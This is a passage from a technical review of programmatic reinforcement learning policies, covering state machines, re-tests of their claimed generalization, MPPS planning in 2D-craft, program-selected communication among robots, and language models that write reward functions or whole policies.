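Networks did generalize on four tasks, including the pendulum and Mountain Car. A heavier pendulum needs more swings to get upright, and a weaker car has to rock back and forth more often to climb its hill. On Mountain Car, the neural policy reached the top in about a quarter less time than the state machine. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain why networks fail to generalize on other tasks. The best rule for the pendulum is to push in whichever direction it is already moving. That rule needs no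 memory, so a network has less to learn than it does in the parking task.

The comparison is flawed because the teacher had an exact model of how each system moves during training, while PPO had to learn by trial and error. Inala and colleagues reply that the networks did almost perfectly in training anyway, and that the test scores are what matter. This shows that the networks had enough information to learn the training tasks, but the teacher's orderly sequences may still have helped the machines generalize. Inala and colleagues did not train a neural network to imitate the same sequences, which would have separated the effect of the teacher from the effect of the program.

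Another result suggests that the car task was hard for PPO even within its training range. Inala and colleagues widened the training range step by step until it included all the test distances. The network's test score rose at first and then fell, because the network got worse at the training tasks themselves. State machines trained on narrower ranges could beat a network trained on the full range.

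All the machines have at most four modes, and Inala and colleagues say they aimed only at problems where a few modes are enough. Every ordered pair of modes may need its own switching condition, so four modes allow 12 conditions and 20 modes allow 380. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites this quadratic growth as a reason state machines are hard to extend to more varied behaviour.

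Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Program Machine Policy*, add that the action rules are too simple and that an accurate model of the environment is often hard to get. They instead put a whole program with loops and branches inside each mode, and use reinforcement learning to decide which program runs next. This method needs no model of the environment, but the switching rule starts out as a neural network, so a further step has to extract a readable state machine from it.

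### Editing the machine by hand

Inala and colleagues' evidence for interpretability is that they could edit the parking machine by hand. They raised the steering angle in mode 1 from 0.35 to its maximum of 0.5, then lowered both gap thresholds to 0.1. They plotted the car's path before and after each change, but ran no user study and did not report how often the edited machines crash. The crash rate would matter because the second edit lets the car get to about a third of the previous distance from its neighbours before it changes direction.

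Inala and colleagues did not prove any properties of the machines. In an undated research statement, Inala lists formal verification as future work. A proof for the parking machine would have to handle nonlinear vehicle motion and a number of passes not known in advance, both of which are harder than anything in VIPER's Pong proof.

### A re-test in 2025

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) tested the claim of better generalization more directly in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They repeated the parking experiment with 30 state machines and 15 neural policies. They trained the neural policies with DQN, an algorithm that chooses from a fixed list of actions, because it did better than PPO in early trials on this task. They tested each policy on 100 starting positions from the training range and 100 from the tighter test range.

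| | Solved all 100 training starts | Average training success | Solved all 100 test starts | Average test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machines | 2 of 30 | 26% | 2 of 30 | 16% |
| DQN policies | 6 of 15 | 86% | 0 of 15 | 18% |

Most of the state machines failed to learn even the training task. This does not necessarily contradict the perfect score from 2020, because the two teams reported different things. Inala and colleagues kept the best of five runs, while Rajabpour and colleagues counted every run. If each run has a 2 in 30 chance of producing a perfect machine, the chance that five runs include at least one is

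$$1 - \left(\tfrac{28}{30}\right)^5 \approx 0.29.$$

On these figures, the original team was only somewhat lucky. But two successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 22%, so the chance of at least one perfect machine among five could be anywhere from 4% to 71%.

Which measure is more useful depends on how someone plans to use the method. If training takes little compute and a simulator is available, it makes sense to train many machines and discard the failures. The two machines that solved every training start also solved every test start, so training performance was a good guide to which ones to keep. It was a poor guide for DQN, where six policies passed the training test but none passed the harder one. Someone who can train only once would do about equally badly with either method.

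Rajabpour and colleagues also compare the drop in success from training to testing, which was 10 percentage points for the state machines and 68 for DQN. This comparison favours the machines because their training success was already low. In relative terms, they still did better, but by a smaller margin, keeping about three-fifths of their training success while the DQN policies kept about a fifth.

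#### Racing cars and grid worlds

The other experiments were less favourable to programs. Verma and colleagues had found that their racing programs transferred to new tracks in the simulator TORCS while neural policies crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs transferred because they drove more slowly, so they halved the weight on forward speed in the neural policy's reward. On the easier training track, 13 of 30 neural policies learned to complete a lap, and of those 13, 76% could also complete one new track and 69% the other. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 learned to complete a lap, but all four could also complete both of their new tracks.

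In Karel, a simulated robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Trivedi and colleagues had trained programs on 8-by-8 or 12-by-12 grids and tested them on 100-by-100 grids, where their neural policies mostly failed. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain network the same few local readings the programs used, plus the robot's last action. This network scored perfectly on four of the five large-grid tasks, compared with two for the programs. Both failed almost completely on the fifth.

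The last action is a very small memory. On a staircase, for example, the readings can be identical going up and going down, and the last action shows which way the robot was moving. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that a decision tree with the same extra input could also express the repetition in the parking task. The form of the policy may therefore have mattered less in these comparisons than what it could observe and what its reward favoured.

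#### A maze that needs a longer memory

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that the usual tests are too easy to show any advantage programs have. They propose a maze with wide corridors, where an agent cannot just follow a wall and has to remember where it has been. A neural policy with memory averaged 0.09 out of 1 on the 20-by-20 training mazes. To find programs, they used FunSearch, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds, it had produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores all cells one step away, then all cells two steps away, and so on. This program scored 1.00 on both the training mazes and 100-by-100 mazes.

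However, the comparison is unfair. Breadth-first search jumps between distant cells as it explores, which Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge a robot in a corridor cannot do. The program can search this way because it reads the position of every wall and of the goal from the simulator, and plans the whole route before the robot moves. But the task as they describe it lets the agent sense only the cells around it. Programs and networks again had different information, the same fault that the re-test found in earlier work. The result also comes from a single run, with a language model whose training data almost certainly included many examples of breadth-first search.

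#### The later version

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues have since revised the paper as *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. "OOD" (out-of-distribution) refers to tasks unlike those in training. The 2025 version found that programs generalized slightly better on parking, but the team writes in the new abstract that neural policies can "match or exceed" programs on all three benchmarks, parking included. The team's project page gives results for TORCS, Karel and the maze but not for parking, so the 2025 figures remain the more detailed evidence on that task.

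The revised paper argues that generalization requires that the class of policies contain one that generalizes and that the search be able to find it. The first condition is the same as Inala and colleagues' realizability. The second is more demanding than their identifiability, which requires only that limited data be enough to single out the right policy. The difference matters in the parking task, where the two machines that fitted all the training starts also handled the tighter spaces, as identifiability would predict, but adaptive teaching failed to find such a machine in 28 of 30 attempts.

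## Programs that direct neural networks

A decision tree or a state machine has to choose every action, so it suits only tasks that short rules can fully control. Bastani and his co-authors have also developed policies in which a program makes the high-level decisions and neural networks do the rest. *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments* (Yang, Inala and colleagues, 2021) introduced the main example, model predictive program synthesis (MPPS).

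Earlier methods of this kind required the user to write a plan for each new task, such as "get wood, build bridge, get gem". If the agent could not see the whole map, the plan also needed branches for whatever the hidden part might contain. With MPPS, the user states only the goal of each task, and a solver finds the plan.

### Components and guessed worlds

The main test is 2D-craft, a game modelled on Minecraft. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid that stone and water divide into zones. It collects materials, turns them into tools at workshops, and uses the tools to get past obstacles. For example, it can break stone with an axe and cross water with a bridge. The agent sees only the cells within two squares of it, plus any it has seen before.

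The user first defines the components, which are the steps a plan may contain. Each component is a logical condition that relates the state before the step (marked −) to the state after it (marked +). For "get wood" the condition, which must hold for all zones $i$ and $j$, is

$$(z^-=i \wedge z^+=j) \Rightarrow (b^-_{i,j}=\text{connected}) \wedge (\rho^+_{j,\text{wood}}=\rho^-_{j,\text{wood}}-1) \wedge (\iota^+_{\text{wood}}=\iota^-_{\text{wood}}+1).$$

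Here $z$ is the agent's zone, $b_{i,j}$ is what lies between zones $i$ and $j$, $\rho$ counts the wood in a zone, and $\iota$ counts the wood the agent carries. The condition means that if the agent starts in zone $i$ and ends in zone $j$, the way between them must be open, and one piece of wood moves from zone $j$ to the agent. It doesn't specify how the agent gets there. Goals have the same form, so "obtain a gem" is $\iota_{\text{gem}} \ge 1$.

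A plan also depends on the unseen part of the map, which Yang and her co-authors' agent predicts with a generative model they call the hallucinator. The model predicts only the quantities that the components use, rather than every cell of the map. These include the number of zones, what separates them, and how much of each material they contain. It learned from 20,000 pairs of partial and complete views that an agent collected while moving at random.

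### Finding a plan for a gem

Each time the agent plans, it draws $m$ guessed worlds $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_m$ (three in the experiments). The score of a plan $p$ is the share of them in which it reaches the goal $\phi$:

$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\,p \text{ solves } \phi \text{ for } \hat{s}_j\,\right].$$

Finding the best plan is a MaxSAT problem, where the goal is to satisfy as many of a set of logical conditions as possible. Z3, the solver that checked VIPER's trees, can also solve MaxSAT problems. The search starts with one-step plans and tries longer ones until a plan's score reaches a set minimum or the plans reach the maximum length.

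In Yang and colleagues' main example, the goal is a gem. The agent starts in a zone with wood and iron, and the only gem is out of sight behind stone. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that two of the three guesses show a single zone with a gem in it, and the third puts the gem behind stone. The scores are then:

| Plan | Guess 1 | Guess 2 | Guess 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get gem | works | works | fails | 2/3 |
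| Build an axe, break the stone, get gem | fails | fails | works | 1/3 |

The axe plan fails in the first two worlds because they contain no stone to break. The agent therefore follows "get gem" and searches its own zone. After $N$ steps (20 in the main experiments) it stops, makes new guesses based on everything it has now seen, and plans again. This time the guesses put the gem in the other zone, so "get gem" no longer works, and the solver finds a longer plan:

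```
get wood; use workbench; get iron; use factory; use axe; get gem
```

The first four steps make the axe. The plan has no branches because replanning makes them unnecessary. A plan that worked on every possible map would be very complicated, and often no such plan exists.

The agent carries out each component with an option, a learned skill that pursues one subgoal and then stops. A neural network selects the moves, and a test taken directly from the component's condition determines when the option stops. Yang and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every completed subgoal. On their own, the options completed their components 93.8% of the time, and most failures occurred because the agent got stuck in one part of the map. A six-step plan would therefore succeed about 68% of the time ($0.938^6$) if failures were independent and the agent never recovered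 from one.

### How well the plans worked

Yang and colleagues also tested MPPS on two other tasks. Box-world is a puzzle in which locked boxes contain the keys to other boxes. Ant-craft replaces the agent in 2D-craft with a simulated four-legged robot, which has to walk but picks things up and builds automatically. The reward is 1 for finishing in time and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the share of tasks finished in time.

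| | 2D-craft | Box-world | Ant-craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end neural network | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| MPPS | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Same method, correct program supplied | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

The last two rows differ only in where the plan comes from, so they make the cleanest comparison. Working out a plan from a partial view lowered the score by just 0.06 in 2D-craft. When every action had a 20% chance of failing, the gap was 0.03 (0.47 against 0.50).

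The advantage over the end-to-end network is harder to interpret because the components contain the rules of the game, including the recipe for every tool, while the network has to learn them from reward. In box-world, where the main rule is that a key opens locks of its own colour, the advantage was only 0.05. Yang and colleagues used fully visible maps to find the plans for training the options, but this does not explain the advantage, because MPPS still did much better than networks trained on fully visible maps.

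The learned guesses made a large difference. An optimistic version of the planner, which chose the shortest plan that could work on any map consistent with what the agent had seen, scored 0.42 in 2D-craft. Random guesses scored 0.48. Exploring the whole zone before making any plan scored 0.024, probably because it used most of the 100 steps allowed.

The guesses helped even though the model got every quantity right in at most 4.8% of cases. It got 71% of the individual quantities right at the start and 86% after 40 steps. Some errors also don't affect the task, such as a wrong amount of grass when the agent needs an axe.

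### What the plan does and does not guarantee

Anyone can read the six-step plan and see why the agent is collecting wood when it needs a gem. But the program only guides the policy, as Yang and colleagues point out, and the networks that control the agent's movements are as opaque as any others. The solver guarantees that the plan reaches the goal only if the guessed world is correct in the respects that affect the plan and every option does what its component requires. The proof about VIPER's Pong player was stronger because it covered every action the tree takes.

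One remedy is to verify the neural skills themselves. In his research statement, Bastani describes a driving policy made of several networks, each for one type of road segment, such as a straight or a turn. He and his colleagues proved that each network drives its segment safely and leaves the car in a state compatible with the next network. The combined policy is therefore safe on any road made of those segments.

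The evidence for generalization is weaker than for the parking car. The 50 test tasks in 2D-craft used new maps, but the map size and the ten kinds of goal were the same as in training. The results show that the agent can plan for an unfamiliar map, but not that it can handle longer tasks than those it trained on.

The user still has to supply the components, though only once for each domain. 2D-craft has 11 components, and the condition for using a workshop has to track every ingredient of everything made there. Writing them is feasible for a game with known rules, but it would be much harder for a household robot. Yang and colleagues leave automatic learning of the components to future work.

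### Choosing whom to ask

*Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication* (Inala, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses a program to make a narrower decision about which robots in a team should exchange information. Suppose two groups of robots have to swap sides without colliding. Each robot can see roughly where the others are but not where they are going, so it has to request that information. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, can learn how much weight to give each reply. But it gives every reply at least a little weight, so every robot has to hear from every other. Cutting a link is a discrete change, so gradients again can't guide the choice of which links to cut.

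The program consists of a few rules, each of which picks one robot to ask. In one learned program, with $d$ for distance, $\theta$ for direction and $\ell$ for the list of robots, the two rules are

$$\text{argmax}(\text{map}(-d,\ \text{filter}(\theta \ge -1.85,\ \ell))), \qquad \text{random}(\text{filter}(d \ge 3.41,\ \ell)).$$

The first rule discards robots in certain directions and picks the nearest of the rest. The second picks a random robot at least 3.41 units away, which in this task means one from the other group. The random choice spreads requests across robots. All the robots run the same program, so under a deterministic rule a whole group might send requests to the same robot.

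The teacher, a transformer with unlimited communication, learns the task first. A search then makes random changes to a program, favouring those that keep the robots' actions close to the teacher's and reduce the load on the busiest robot. Finally, the transformer trains again, receiving only the messages that the program selects.

On two group-flying tasks, the robots did about as well as with full communication, and the busiest robot had fewer links than under the other methods. On a third task, where the robots had to divide a set of goals among themselves, they did slightly worse than with full communication and about as well as robots that communicated only with their nearest neighbours, but the busiest robot again had fewer links.

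*In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 review of transformers' weaknesses, describes such rules as inherently interpretable. The rules do show which agent communicates with which, but the messages are lists of numbers that a network produces, and Inala and colleagues say that the messages' contents still need study.

### Writing the reward instead of the policy

In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang, Bastani and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to write a reward function, then trained an ordinary neural policy on it with PPO.

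GPT-4 takes the simulator's code and a description of the task and writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python. Each function that runs is used to train a policy, and the policies are ranked by a separate, human-supplied measure of success. GPT-4 then receives the best function, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Five rounds in each of five restarts can require 400 training runs for a single task.

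Across 29 tasks, these reward functions beat expert-written ones on 83%, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. They also helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen, after it had learned to turn the pen to any given position.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with L2R, a method that limits a language model to combining reward terms people have defined in advance. These terms are much like a DSL, and in the tests they included parts of the experts' reward functions. L2R performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as cart-pole but much worse on tasks with many joints. Restricting the language had made earlier program searches feasible, but here it limited what a capable language model could write.

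A readable reward function lets people see what training encourages and correct it, although the finished network does not always behave that way. In one test, a person described in words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the new gait, which was slower but more stable.

### Language models that write the whole policy

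*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) calls language models that write code a "DSL-free alternative" to program synthesis. In an early example, *Code as Policies* (2023), a language model writes Python programs that control a robot by combining ready-made movements. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists successors that write code for robot swarms and more complex manipulation.

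Some methods still use a DSL. In LLM-GS (2025), a language model guides the search for a program written in one, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the difficulty of getting the model to follow the DSL's rules remains a core limitation. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites a Python policy that several agents share. People still supply a library of functions that the model can call for tasks such as finding a path.

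Bastani's research has moved in the same direction. Most of the 2025 papers in the online bibliography *Osbert Bastani* are about language models, though it also lists *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* and *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) went furthest in replacing earlier methods. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, they gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of a game or simulator and had it write the entire policy. The agent could test and revise its program, but the method used no reinforcement learning.

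These programs beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on 15 of 16 tasks, usually after far less practice. In a small maze with a locked door, they reached 80% success after 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a strong neural method. They did worse on tasks that needed precise control of many joints. On simulated walking and running robots, where every method learned from recorded data, the programs scored 59.9 on average and the best neural method scored 80.6.

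Access to the source code mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Programs written without it did worse on eight of the 16 tasks, equally well on five and better on three. Much of the performance therefore came from the language model, which had probably learned about these popular benchmarks in training. The method also no longer uses a solver to establish that a plan reaches its goal under stated assumptions. Zhang and colleagues instead judged the programs by running them.

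Some of the programs are easy to follow. The program for one StarCraft battle makes a long-range unit retreat if the nearest enemy melee fighter is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 just after the unit has fired. But a policy written in ordinary Python need not be readable. For one running robot, the agent wrote a program that fits a statistical model to recorded movements, and reading that code reveals little about how the robot will move. A DSL of simple rules would have excluded such a program.

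The programs often failed when conditions changed, but they were usually easy to adapt. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the agent's view in four grid worlds from 7-by-7 to 5-by-5, the programs' success rate fell from 100% to 1% or less because they expected input in a different format. The coding agent then revised each program once, without testing it, and success rose to at least 98%. In a StarCraft battle of 27 units against 30, however, the revised program never won. The parking machine worked in tighter spaces without revision.
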